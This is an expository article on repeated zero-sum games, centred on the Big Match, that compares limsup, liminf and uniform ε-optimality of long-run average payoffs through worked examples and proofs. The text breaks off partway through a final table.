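# Limsup, liminf and uniform ε-optimality for long-run average payoffs in repeated zero-sum games

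## The Big Match and long-run average payoffs

In game theory, limsup, liminf and uniform ε-optimality are three standards for judging a strategy by its long-run average payoff per round in a zero-sum game that two players repeat forever. They differ because this average may keep rising and falling without settling, and a strategy that is nearly optimal by one standard may do very badly by another. Much of what game theorists know about the difference comes from the Big Match, a small game in which each player has two choices.

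In a two-player zero-sum game, Player 2 pays whatever Player 1 receives, so Player 1 wants the payoff high and Player 2 wants it low. In Lloyd Shapley's 1953 model of a zero-sum *stochastic game*, play takes place over many stages, and at each stage the game is in one of finitely many *states*. Both players know the state, choose their actions simultaneously, and then see what the other chose. The state and the two actions determine the stage payoff and the probabilities of the next state. A repeated game in the narrow sense has just one state. An *absorbing state* is one that play never leaves, and an *absorbing game* has only one state that play can leave.

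*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) sets out the standard vocabulary for strategies. A *mixed action* is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as "stop with probability 1/3, otherwise continue". A *history* is the record of all past states and actions, together with the current state. A *strategy* assigns a mixed action to every possible history, so a player's choice can depend on the whole past. Two restricted kinds of strategy matter throughout this subject. In a *Markov strategy*, the mixed action depends only on the current state and the stage number, and in a *stationary strategy*, it depends only on the current state.

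A strategy of Player 1 *guarantees* an amount if his expected payoff is at least that amount whatever Player 2 does. The *value* of the game is the number v such that, for every ε > 0, Player 1 can guarantee v − ε and Player 2 can keep Player 1's expected payoff to at most v + ε. A strategy of Player 1 is *optimal* if it guarantees v exactly.

### The rules

In each round of the Big Match, Player 1 either continues or stops, while Player 2 declares the round safe or unsafe (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký, 2016, *The Big Match in Small Space*). Neither knows the other's choice when making his own. The table gives Player 1's payoff.

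| | Player 2 declares the round safe | Player 2 declares the round unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 continues** | 1 this round, and play goes on | 0 this round, and play goes on |
| **Player 1 stops** | 0 in this and every later round | 1 in this and every later round |

"Safe" means safe to continue. Player 1 should continue in a safe round and stop in an unsafe one, and Player 2 tries to make him do the opposite. As a stochastic game, the Big Match has three states: the initial state and two absorbing states, one with payoff 0 forever and the other with payoff 1 forever.

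Dean Gillette introduced the Big Match in 1957, and David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson published the first analysis of it in 1968. In *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman present it as a variant of Odd and Even, an ancient game in which one player hides some pebbles and the other guesses whether their number is odd or even. If the players simply repeated Odd and Even, neither could do better than to choose at random with equal probabilities in every round. The Big Match adds the rule that the first time Player 1 chooses a particular one of his two actions, the result of that round becomes permanent.

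While the game is live, Player 1 has always continued, so the only information in the history is Player 2's declarations. A stationary strategy for Player 1 is therefore a single stopping probability used in every round. A Markov strategy is a sequence of stopping probabilities, one for each round, fixed before play begins. A general strategy may vary the stopping probability in response to Player 2's past declarations. Player 2 learns nothing from a live game except that it is still live, so each of his pure strategies (those without randomisation) amounts to a fixed sequence of safe and unsafe rounds.

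### Player 2's half

Player 2 can easily protect himself by tossing a fair coin in every round and declaring the round safe on heads and unsafe on tails. If Player 1 continues, he gets 1 or 0 with equal probability. If he stops, he locks in 0 or 1 with equal probability, since that round's coin is independent of everything he could have based his decision on. The expected payoff is therefore exactly 1/2 at every stage, against every strategy, and Player 2 doesn't need to know the past, the stage number or how long the game will last.

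Player 2 cannot hold Player 1's expected payoff below 1/2. Neyman (2026) gives a short proof in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*. Given any strategy of Player 2, let qₜ be the probability that he declares round t unsafe if Player 1 has always continued. If qₜ never exceeds 1/2, Player 1 can continue forever and expect at least 1/2 in every round. Otherwise, Player 1 can continue until the first round in which qₜ exceeds 1/2 and stop in that round. He then expects at least 1/2 in each earlier round and more than 1/2 in each round from then on.

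This argument lets Player 1 choose his reply after learning Player 2's strategy, so it shows only that Player 2 cannot push the payoff below 1/2. To guarantee 1/2, Player 1 needs one strategy that works against every strategy of Player 2, and whether he has one depends on how the players measure the payoff of the whole game.

### A known end, or a discount rate

Suppose the game lasts a fixed number of rounds, T, that both players know, and the payoff is the average over those rounds. Player 1 can then secure exactly 1/2. His rule, as Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman state it, is to stop with probability 1/(k+1) when k rounds remain, counting the current one, so he stops with probability 1/(T+1) in the first round and 1/2 in the last.

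The rule comes from working backwards. Assume that Player 1 can secure an expected total of (k−1)/2 over the last k−1 rounds. With k rounds left, his choice is then a one-shot game with these expected totals:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 1 + (k−1)/2 | (k−1)/2 |
| **Stop** | 0 | k |

If he stops with probability p, he expects (1−p)(k+1)/2 against "safe" and pk + (1−p)(k−1)/2 against "unsafe". The first falls as p rises and the second grows, so the best p makes them equal. This gives 1−p = pk, or p = 1/(k+1), and both then equal k/2, an average of 1/2 per round. The claim holds trivially when no rounds are left, so by induction it holds for every k.

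Two rounds are enough to check the arithmetic. Player 1 stops in the opening round with probability 1/3 and, if the game is still live, in the last round with probability 1/2. Player 2 has four possible sequences:

| Player 2's declarations | Player 1's expected total |
|---|---|
| safe, safe | (1/3)·0 + (2/3)·(1 + 1/2) = 1 |
| safe, unsafe | (1/3)·0 + (2/3)·(1 + 1/2) = 1 |
| unsafe, safe | (1/3)·2 + (2/3)·(0 + 1/2) = 1 |
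| unsafe, unsafe | (1/3)·2 + (2/3)·(0 + 1/2) = 1 |

The total is 1 in every row, so the average is 1/2 whatever Player 2 does. If Player 1 had used probability 1/2 in both rounds, as he would in plain Odd and Even, the sequence "safe, safe" would have reduced his expected total to 3/4. A mistaken stop loses more the earlier it comes, because Player 1 gets 0 in every round that follows, so the stopping probability must start low and rise towards the end.

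The other classical way to measure a long game is to discount it. For a discount rate λ between 0 and 1, the λ-discounted payoff is

λ·[r₁ + (1−λ)r₂ + (1−λ)²r₃ + …],

where rₜ is the payoff of stage t. The weights add up to 1, and each is smaller than the one before by the factor 1−λ. One can also think of λ as the chance that the contest breaks off after any given round, which is close to how Shapley first set up stochastic games. The optimal stopping probability is now λ/(1+λ) in every round, as Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, note. The same balancing gives it. If play from the next round on is worth 1/2, stopping with probability p yields (1−p)(1+λ)/2 against "safe" and p + (1−p)(1−λ)/2 against "unsafe". These are equal when p = λ/(1+λ), and both are then 1/2.

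Setting λ = 1/k turns λ/(1+λ) into 1/(k+1), so Player 1 should play the absorbing action with the same probability in a discounted game with rate 1/k as in a game with k rounds to go. He can use a stationary strategy in the discounted game because the future looks the same at every round. With a fixed horizon, he needs a Markov strategy that depends on the number of rounds left. He doesn't need to remember Player 2's past actions in either case.

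The value of the Big Match is 1/2 for every horizon and every discount rate, which is unusual because values generally change with the length of the game. Renault gives an absorbing game with the same four payoffs in a different arrangement, where only one pair of actions lets the game continue. Its discounted value is 1/(1+√λ), which rises from 1/2 towards 1 as the discount rate λ shrinks.

The optimal strategy in the Big Match does depend on the number of rounds. To secure the full 1/2, Player 1 must stop in the first round with probability 1/3 in a two-round game and 1/101 in a hundred-round game. No strategy is therefore exactly optimal for both lengths, and if he does not know the length, he cannot calculate the right probability. This probability approaches zero as the game gets longer, but he cannot simply never stop, because Player 2 could then declare every round unsafe. In the infinite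 game, Player 1 can guarantee a payoff within any ε > 0 of 1/2 but has no optimal strategy.

### When the average does not settle

Gillette was interested in this game without an end or a discount. The natural measure of a player's success is then the *running average*, (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n, as n grows. If it converges, its limit is the obvious candidate for the payoff of the infinite game. If Player 1 eventually stops in the Big Match, the running average converges to 0 or 1, because the finitely many rounds before the stop carry less and less weight. If he never stops, the running average is the share of rounds so far that Player 2 has declared safe, and Player 2 can choose which rounds to declare safe so that this share has no limit.

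Suppose Player 1 keeps continuing while Player 2 alternates between safe and unsafe rounds in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8, …, starting with a safe block. Each safe round then pays 1 and each unsafe round pays 0.

| Block | Rounds in block | Payoff per round | Rounds so far | Total so far | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 |
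| 4 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 31 | 21 | 21/31 ≈ 0.677 |
| 6 | 32 | 0 | 63 | 21 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 64 | 1 | 127 | 85 | 85/127 ≈ 0.669 |

The average rises throughout each block of ones and falls throughout each block of zeros, so its peaks and troughs lie at the ends of blocks. Every trough is exactly 1/3. A peak after n rounds has height 2/3 + 1/(3n), which decreases to 2/3 as n grows. The average keeps oscillating because each block is one round longer than all the earlier blocks combined. If the blocks had a constant length, the average would converge to 1/2.

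Mathematicians describe such a sequence by its highest and lowest long-run levels. The *limsup* (limit superior) of a sequence a₁, a₂, … is the limit, as n grows, of the least upper bound of all terms from the n-th onward. Dropping more terms cannot raise this bound, so it approaches a limit if the sequence is bounded. In the doubling-block stream, the least upper bound of the running averages is 1 from round 1 onward, 5/7 from round 2 onward, 21/31 from round 8 onward and 85/127 from round 32 onward, and the limit is 2/3.

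The *liminf* (limit inferior) is the limit, as n grows, of the greatest lower bound of all terms from the n-th onward. For this stream it is 1/3.

The limsup is the highest level that the running average comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. With a limsup of 2/3, the average is above 2/3 − δ infinitely often for every δ > 0, but above 2/3 + δ only finitely often. The liminf is the lowest such level. The two are equal exactly when the average converges, and then both equal its limit.

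Here the limsup and liminf are 1/3 apart, and the average passes close to every level in between again and again, since round n can move it by at most 1/n. Discounting does not remove the ambiguity, because the discounted payoff of this stream also keeps oscillating as λ tends to 0.

Any definition of the payoff in the infinite game therefore has to specify how to value streams like this one. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký mention the liminf, the limsup and Banach limits, which assign even a non-convergent sequence a single number between its liminf and limsup. The choice matters in the Big Match, where Player 2 can hold Player 1 to 1/2. The doubling-block stream gives Player 1 more than that if it is valued by its limsup, 2/3, and less if it is valued by its liminf, 1/3.

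## Limsup and liminf guarantees

In a game, the stream of payoffs depends on both players and on chance. Suppose Player 1 uses the strategy σ and Player 2 uses the strategy τ. Their random choices then produce a *play*, the full infinite record of states and actions, and every play has its own running averages with their own limsup and liminf. Write r̄ₙ for the running average after n rounds and E for the expectation over plays when the players use σ and τ. Let v be the value of the game and let ε > 0. A strategy σ of Player 1 is

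- *limsup ε-optimal* if E[limsup r̄ₙ] ≥ v − ε for every strategy τ of Player 2;
- *liminf ε-optimal* if E[liminf r̄ₙ] ≥ v − ε for every strategy τ of Player 2.

*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) uses these terms in its introduction. The same number v can appear in both lines because the limsup and liminf values are equal in every finite stochastic game, which follows from the main theorem of *Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982).

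Player 1 may choose a different σ for each ε, but each σ must meet the guarantee against every opponent strategy. Checking pure strategies is enough, as Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký observe, since the payoff against a randomising opponent is a weighted average of payoffs against pure strategies. In the Big Match, v is 1/2, so a liminf 0.01-optimal strategy secures an expected liminf of at least 0.49. With ε = 1/2, every strategy satisfies the definitions, because payoffs are never negative.

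For example, suppose Player 2 declares rounds safe and unsafe in the doubling blocks described above, so that round 1 is safe and rounds 2 and 3 are unsafe. Player 1 stops in round 1 with probability 1/4, stops in round 2 with probability 1/4, and otherwise continues forever.

| Play | Probability | Limsup | Liminf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops in round 1 (safe) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 stops in round 2 (unsafe) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
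| Player 1 never stops | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Expectation** | | **7/12** | **5/12** |

The expected limsup is above the value and the expected liminf is below it. The strategy guarantees neither amount, because another opponent could declare the first two rounds safe and all later rounds unsafe, which would make both expectations 0. The strategy is therefore not ε-optimal for either the limsup or the liminf for any ε < 1/2.

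The liminf of a stream is never above its limsup, so every liminf ε-optimal strategy is also limsup ε-optimal. The converse is false.

### The roles reverse for Player 2

Player 2 wants the average payoff to be low, so an upper bound on the limsup is a stronger guarantee for him than the same bound on the liminf. If τ ensures that E[limsup r̄ₙ] ≤ v + ε for every σ, it bounds the expected value of the highest level to which the average keeps returning. A bound on E[liminf r̄ₙ] only requires the average to keep coming back down, however high it climbs in between.

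The roles of limsup and liminf are reversed for Player 2 because he receives −rₜ in round t, and the limsup of a sequence is minus the liminf of its negative. For each player, the more demanding criterion is therefore the liminf of his own average payoff.

Mertens and Neyman's theorem provides the demanding guarantee for both players. For every ε > 0, Player 1 has a strategy that keeps the expected liminf at v − ε or more, and Player 2 has one that keeps the expected limsup at v + ε or less. If they use these strategies against each other, the expected gap between limsup and liminf is at most 2ε, so large permanent swings in the running average can occur with substantial probability only if at least one player uses a different strategy.

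In the Big Match, Player 2 meets the demanding criterion exactly by tossing a fair coin each round. Player 1 still gets 1/2 on average if he stops. If he never stops, the share of safe rounds converges to 1/2 with probability 1, by the law of large numbers. The expected limsup is therefore 1/2 whatever Player 1 does.

### A strategy that is optimal for one and worst for the other

The limsup and liminf of the average payoff can differ even in a game where Player 2 has no choices to make. In every round, Player 1 picks a payoff of 0 or 1. The value is 1, and he can secure it under either criterion by always picking 1.

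Suppose the player now alternates between blocks of zeros and blocks of ones, of lengths 1!, 2!, 3!, …, starting with a zero. This sequence is the first example in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* by Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, who also turn it into a decision problem with one state and two actions.

| Block | Rounds in block | Payoff per round | Rounds so far | Total so far | Running average |
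|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 | 33 | 26 | 0.788 |
| 5 | 120 | 0 | 153 | 26 | 0.170 |
| 6 | 720 | 1 | 873 | 746 | 0.855 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0 | 5,913 | 746 | 0.126 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 1 | 46,233 | 41,066 | 0.888 |

The swings widen because each block is eventually much longer than all earlier blocks combined. Before block k there are 1! + 2! + … + (k−1)! rounds. The last term is k!/k. The other k−2 terms are each at most (k−2)!, so they sum to at most (k−2)·(k−2)!, which is less than k!/k. The total number of earlier rounds is therefore less than 2/k times the length of block k. The average is above 1 − 2/k at the end of a block of ones and below 2/k at the end of a block of zeros. Since every average lies between 0 and 1, the limsup is 1 and the liminf is 0.

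This strategy is exactly optimal under the limsup criterion, where it is as good as always picking 1, but it is as bad as always picking 0 under the liminf criterion.

If each block is q times as long as the one before, the limsup is q/(q+1) and the liminf is 1/(q+1). Doubling blocks, where q = 2, therefore give 2/3 and 1/3. With factorial blocks, the ratio of successive block lengths grows without bound, so the limsup is 1 and the liminf is 0.

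Bishop and colleagues prove that the factorial strategy's discounted payoff also comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 as the discount rate λ tends to 0. For any bounded stream, the limiting range of the discounted payoff lies within that of the running average, and it can be strictly narrower. In another of their examples, counting rounds from 0, the payoff is 0 from round k! to round 2·k! − 1 for every k, and 1 otherwise. Just after such a run of zeros, about half of all payoffs so far have been 0, so the liminf of the running average is 1/2. But when λ is small, the discounted payoff never falls much below 3/4. Rounds m to 2m−1 carry a total discounted weight of x − x², where x = (1−λ)ᵐ, which is at most 1/4, and the other runs of zeros are too early or too late to matter much at the same discount rate.

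### Where the expectation goes

Both definitions take the limsup or liminf of each play first and average over plays afterwards. One could instead average over plays at each round and then look at the long-run behaviour of the numbers E[r̄ₙ]. Yu (2021), in *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies*, defines all four possibilities for Markov decision processes, which are stochastic games with only one player. For payoffs between 0 and 1 they always stand in the same order:

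E[liminf r̄ₙ] ≤ liminf E[r̄ₙ] ≤ limsup E[r̄ₙ] ≤ E[limsup r̄ₙ].

The middle inequality holds for any sequence. The first is a case of Fatou's lemma. To prove it, let bₙ be the infimum of the averages r̄ₘ over m ≥ n in a given play. Then E[bₙ] ≤ E[r̄ₘ] for every m ≥ n, so E[bₙ] ≤ liminf E[r̄ₘ]. As n grows, bₙ increases to liminf r̄ₙ. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, E[bₙ] increases to E[liminf r̄ₙ], which is therefore also at most liminf E[r̄ₙ]. Applying the same argument to 1 − r̄ₙ gives the last inequality.

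The inequalities can be strict. In the game where Player 1 picks his own payoffs, suppose he tosses a fair coin before the first round. On heads he follows the factorial blocks, and on tails he follows their complement, with ones and zeros exchanged. Every round then has an expected payoff of 1/2, so E[r̄ₙ] is 1/2 for every n. But the running average has limsup 1 and liminf 0 on either stream, so its expected limsup is 1 and its expected liminf is 0. If heads instead has probability 2/3, the two middle quantities, liminf E[r̄ₙ] and limsup E[r̄ₙ], also differ. When the factorial stream has running average a, the expected running average is (2/3)a + (1/3)(1−a) = 1/3 + a/3, which oscillates between levels near 1/3 and 2/3.

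| Coin | E[liminf r̄ₙ] | liminf E[r̄ₙ] | limsup E[r̄ₙ] | E[limsup r̄ₙ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Heads with probability 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

If a thousand people played this way, each with their own fair coin, about half would have an average payoff of 0.126 after 5,913 rounds, and the rest would have an average of 0.874. The group's average would stay near 1/2 throughout, even though no individual player would have steady payoffs.

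The position of the expectation can even decide whether a strategy is optimal or worthless. Let Player 1 keep the factorial blocks but make a fresh random choice at the start of each one. In block k he picks 0 throughout with probability 1/k and 1 throughout otherwise. The expected payoff per round in block k is 1 − 1/k, so E[r̄ₙ] tends to 1, and the strategy is optimal if the expectation goes inside the limit. Yet the blocks of zeros never die out. The probability that blocks K to M all pay 1 is

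(1 − 1/K)·(1 − 1/(K+1))·…·(1 − 1/M) = (K−1)/M,

which tends to 0 as M grows. With probability 1, then, infinitely many blocks pay 0, and each of them pulls the average below 2/k by its end. The expected liminf is 0, the lowest possible. A bad block becomes ever less likely at any given time, but a player who goes on long enough is certain to meet another one.

The four quantities can differ for a particular strategy, but the best that a player can achieve is often the same for all four. *An expected average reward criterion* proves this for decision processes with finitely many states and bounded rewards. Thuijsman and Vrieze (1987), in *The Bad Match; A Total Reward Stochastic Game*, note that E[liminf r̄ₙ] and liminf E[r̄ₙ] also give the same value in finite stochastic games.

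With infinitely many states, as Yu remarks, all four optimal values can differ. This is easy to see from Bishop and colleagues' construction. The states form a line, play moves one state along each round, and each state pays the corresponding term of the factorial stream. The players have no choices, so the value is 1 under the limsup and 0 under the liminf. If a toss of the loaded coin first determines whether play follows this line or a second one with the complementary payoffs, the four values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

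Bounded payoffs keep the four quantities within a fixed distance of one another. This can fail for total rewards, which Thuijsman and Vrieze study, because the payoff is then the long-run average of the player's accumulated winnings, which can grow without limit. They report an example from Neyman in which the accumulated winnings follow a random walk. The liminf of the expected average is 0, but the expected liminf is minus infinity, because in every realisation of the walk the average repeatedly falls below any bound.

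For Player 1, E[liminf r̄ₙ] is the smallest of the four quantities, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the other three and on every Banach limit of the sequence E[r̄ₙ]. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, therefore describe the expected-liminf guarantee as the strongest possible in the infinite game. When proving that some kind of strategy fails, the strongest result is failure by the expected limsup, because it implies failure by the other three.

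### Different names for the same thing

Authors often use "ε-optimal" without qualification, but they mean different things by it. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (*Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games*, 2002) put the expectation inside the limit. Others add a requirement about long finite games.

| Source | Term in the source | Meaning for Player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Big Match in Small Space* | ε-supremum-optimal | limsup ε-optimal |
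| | ε-optimal | liminf ε-optimal |
| *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* | limiting-average ε-optimal | liminf ε-optimal |
| | ε-optimal | liminf ε-optimal, and also within ε of the value in all sufficiently long finite games |
| Flesch and colleagues | ε-optimal | liminf E[r̄ₙ] ≥ v − ε against every opponent |

*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* uses the terms "liminf ε-optimal" in its introduction and "limiting-average ε-optimal" in its formal definitions for the same notion.

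Flesch and colleagues judge both players by liminf E[r̄ₙ], which is strict for Player 1 and lenient for Player 2. Suppose Player 2 alone picks the payoffs, so the value is 0, and he plays the factorial blocks. The liminf is then 0, so he counts as optimal even though the average payoff is nearly 1 at infinitely many horizons. Mertens and Neyman's guarantee for Player 2 rules this out because it bounds the limsup.

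### Long games and losing streaks

Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký suggest that the liminf suits cases where an infinite game is used to model a long game of unspecified length, and a player wants his average payoff to be good once enough rounds have passed. They interpret the limsup as describing the ability to recover from a losing streak of any length.

In the factorial stream, a player who must stop at a time he does not control may end after round 5,913 with an average of 0.126, and later troughs are lower still. The liminf measures this risk. The limsup is more appropriate for a player who can wait and stop when his average is high. His average always recovers, but more and more slowly. After the 5,040 zeros of block 7, it takes 40,320 consecutive ones to raise it to 0.888. In general, a player whose average has fallen to about 0 after n rounds needs about 9n rounds with payoff 1 to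 raise it to 0.9, and the limsup does not account for the length of that wait.

In the Big Match, nothing can repair a stop in a safe round. A limsup ε-optimal strategy may still lead to such a stop in a large share of plays, provided that the other plays make up for it in expectation. The strategy therefore recovers on average over plays, but not necessarily in each one.

The liminf also has a limitation as a model of long finite games. If a play has liminf L, then for every δ > 0 its running average eventually stays at or above L − δ. But the round after which this holds can differ between plays, and Player 2 may be able to delay it as long as he likes.

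## Uniform guarantees

A uniform guarantee comes with a deadline that Player 2 cannot postpone. A strategy σ of Player 1 is *uniform ε-optimal* if there is a number N such that

E[r̄ₙ] ≥ v − ε for every n ≥ N and every strategy τ of Player 2.

Player 1 may choose a different σ for each ε, and N may depend on both ε and σ, but the same N must work against every strategy of Player 2. Player 2 must guarantee E[r̄ₙ] ≤ v + ε for every n ≥ N and every σ. In the Big Match, he does this with N = 1 and ε = 0 by tossing a fair coin at every stage to choose his action.

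If N could depend on the opponent's strategy τ, player 1 would only need the expected running average against each τ to stay at or above v − ε from some stage on. This is almost the same as the condition liminf E[r̄ₙ] ≥ v − ε, which Flesch and colleagues use and which does not require a single N to work for every τ.

A strategy σ of Player 1 is uniformly ε-optimal if there is a round N such that, for every n ≥ N and every strategy of Player 2, the expected average payoff over the first n rounds is at least v − ε. Player 2 may use a different strategy for each n, as if he knew when the game would end and Player 1 did not.

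Player 1's optimal strategy for a hundred-round Big Match fails this test. If Player 2 declares every round safe, Player 1 stops within the hundred rounds with probability 100/101, but late enough to collect 50 of the 100 available points on average. In a game of a million rounds, stopping that early loses him nearly all the available points. Even if he continues in every later round after surviving the first hundred, his expected average payoff is only about 0.01.

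A number v is the *uniform value* of a game if, for every ε > 0, both players have strategies that meet their uniform requirements for v. Let vₙ be the value of the n-round game. If vₙ converges, its limit is roughly what a long game is worth when the players know its length. Renault motivates the uniform value by asking whether a single strategy can secure that amount in all long games at once, which the convergence of vₙ does not settle.

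A game has at most one uniform value. If v and w were both uniform values, Player 1 could play a strategy that guarantees v − ε in long games while Player 2 played one that guarantees w + ε. The expected average payoff would then be at least v − ε and at most w + ε. Since ε is arbitrary, v ≤ w, and exchanging v and w gives the reverse inequality. If the uniform value v exists, it is the limit of vₙ, because the two players' guarantees place vₙ between v − ε and v + ε for all large n. Every finite stochastic game has a uniform value by Mertens and Neyman's theorem. In other games, vₙ can converge even though there is no uniform value. *On values of repeated games with signals* (2014) gives the example of a Big Match in which the players receive no information during play.

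### From long horizons to small discount rates

A player who can do well in every sufficiently long game can also do well at every sufficiently small discount rate, with the same strategy. The reason is that a discounted payoff is a weighted average of running averages:

Σ λ(1−λ)ᵗ⁻¹ rₜ = Σ λ²n(1−λ)ⁿ⁻¹ r̄ₙ,

where the sums run over t = 1, 2, … and n = 1, 2, ….

To derive the identity, let wₜ = λ(1−λ)ᵗ⁻¹ be the discount weight of round t. Between rounds n and n+1 the weight drops by wₙ − wₙ₊₁ = λ²(1−λ)ⁿ⁻¹. Since the weights fall to zero, wₜ equals the sum of all the drops from round t onward. The drop at n is therefore part of the weight of each round from 1 to n, so it multiplies r₁ + … + rₙ = n·r̄ₙ. Setting every payoff to 1 shows that the coefficients on the right-hand side add to 1.

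Now let σ be uniform ε-optimal with deadline N. The averages before round N have a total coefficient of at most λ²(1 + 2 + … + (N−1)), which is less than λ²N²/2. All later averages have expectation at least v − ε. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected discounted payoff is therefore at least

v − ε − λ²N²/2

against every opponent. If λ ≤ √(2ε)/N, this is at least v − 2ε, which agrees with the remark of Solan and Vieille (2000), in *Uniform Value in Recursive Games*, that such strategies are 2ε-optimal at every small enough discount rate.

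For example, a strategy that guarantees v − 0.01 from round 1,000 on also guarantees v − 0.015 at the discount rate 1/10,000. The discount rate has to be small compared with 1/N because the uniform guarantee does not cover the averages before round N, and at λ = 1/N these have about 26% of the total weight when N is large.

The argument hardly depends on the form of discounting. Monderer and Sorin (1993), in *Asymptotic Properties in Dynamic Programming*, give the same identity for any weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … that sum to 1. The coefficient of r̄ₙ is then n(wₙ − wₙ₊₁), and the averages before round N have total weight at most (N−1)w₁. A uniform guarantee therefore covers every nonincreasing weighting whose first weight is small compared with 1/N. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, treats this as protection against uncertain time preferences and gives the example of a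 government whose members disagree about the discount rate. The government could use one strategy that is nearly optimal for all of them, provided they are all patient enough.

Inferring a guarantee for long horizons from one for small discount rates is harder than the reverse. The second of Bishop and colleagues' streams described earlier has a discounted average payoff of nearly 3/4 or more at every small discount rate, but an average payoff of only about 1/2 at infinitely many horizons.

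*Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (Renault, 2008) uses the same kind of discrepancy to build a one-player problem with infinitely many states. The player can collect a constant payoff forever, or leave at a time of his choice and receive a fixed stream of zeros and ones. The constant equals the limsup of the stream's discounted payoff as the discount rate λ tends to 0, so staying is nearly optimal whenever λ is small. But the stream's running average rises well above the constant infinitely often. For those horizons the player should leave at once, and the problem has no uniform value.

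Under stronger conditions, the two kinds of robustness coincide. Khlopin (2018), in *One simple remark concerning the uniform value*, considers strategies whose shortfall from the best possible payoff tends to zero uniformly over all starting states. Such a strategy is optimal for long horizons if and only if it is optimal for small discount rates. The result also requires that the values converge uniformly, and that both the values and the strategy's payoffs approximately satisfy the usual recursion between the present and the continuation.

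### A delay that the opponent controls

Neither the uniform criterion nor the liminf criterion implies the other. We can prove this with two strategies for the earlier game, in which Player 1 alone picks a payoff of 0 or 1 in every round and the value is 1.

For the first strategy, Player 2 has a button that has no effect on the payoffs. Player 1 picks 1 until Player 2 first presses the button. If that happens in round m, Player 1 picks 0 in the next m² rounds and 1 in every round after that.

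Against every opponent, this strategy produces only finitely many zeros. The running average therefore converges to 1 in every play, and the strategy is exactly optimal under the liminf criterion. But after m + m² rounds, only the first m had payoff 1, so the average is m/(m + m²) = 1/(m+1).

| Round of first press | Zeros that follow | Lowest average | Round in which it occurs | Average is back at 0.9 in round |
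|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.091 | 110 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0099 | 10,100 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 1,001,000 | 10,000,000 |

In each row, the average eventually stays at 0.9 or above, but no single round N works as the starting point for all rows. For any N, Player 2 can press in a round m ≥ N and push the average down to 1/(m+1) at a later round. Player 1's strategy is therefore not uniform ε-optimal for any ε < 1. For every large horizon n, Player 2 can hold the average to about 1/√n by pressing in a round close to √n.

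Player 1 also does badly when the discount rate is small. At λ = 10⁻⁶, a press in round 10,000 leads to a hundred million rounds with payoff 0, and his discounted payoff is just under 0.01.

The liminf suits a long game of unspecified length, as Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký suggest, if Player 2 first fixes his plan and the game then lasts long enough for that plan. If Player 2 knows that the game will last 10,100 rounds, he can press in round 100, and Player 1 ends with an average below 0.01 despite his perfect liminf.

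Player 2 doesn't need to know the exact length. If all lengths from 1 to 10,100 are equally likely and neither player learns which one has come up, a press in round 100 still reduces Player 1's expected average to about 0.056. More rounds would not help Player 1, because Player 2 can press later.

The suggestion is sound when there is no opponent. Renault defines the uniform value of a one-player deterministic problem through the liminf of the running average, and interprets it as what the player can secure when the horizon is large and unknown. The suggestion also holds with chance moves. As Venel and Ziliotto (2015) point out in *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Fatou's lemma implies that if the expected liminf is at least v − ε, then liminf E[r̄ₙ] ≥ v − ε. For every δ > 0, there is then an N after which the expected average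 stays above v − ε − δ. No opponent can make this N too small in a one-player problem, but the argument fails when the button is present.

Solan and Vieille give an example with infinitely many states in which a delay of this kind affects the game itself, whatever strategy Player 1 uses. Only Player 2 has any choices, and all payoffs are 0 until play reaches an absorbing state. While Player 2 waits, there is a small chance in each round that the payoff becomes 1 forever, but these chances add up to at most 1/16. If he acts in round k, then with probability 1/2 the payoff becomes −1 forever, and with probability 1/2 it stays at 0 for about k more rounds and then becomes 2 forever.

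In the infinite game, Player 2 does better to wait forever than to act, since −1 and 2 average to 1/2. In a game of n rounds, however, he can wait until the middle and then act, so that the game ends before the payoff of 2 can arrive. The expected average payoff is then at most −1/8 for large n. Player 1's long-run average is therefore positive against every strategy of Player 2, but in every sufficiently long finite game Player 2 can make the expected average negative by timing his action well.

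### Bad stretches that become rare but never end

The second strategy needs no button. Player 1 divides the positive integers into consecutive sets {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on, where the k-th set has k numbers. From each set he draws one number j uniformly at random, and he picks 0 in rounds 2ʲ + 1 to 2ʲ⁺¹. He picks 1 in all other rounds.

| Set | Rounds to which it applies | Probability of a 0 in each round | Expected running average at the end |
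|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3–4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| {2, 3} | 5–16 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| {4, 5, 6} | 17–128 | 1/3 | 0.65 |
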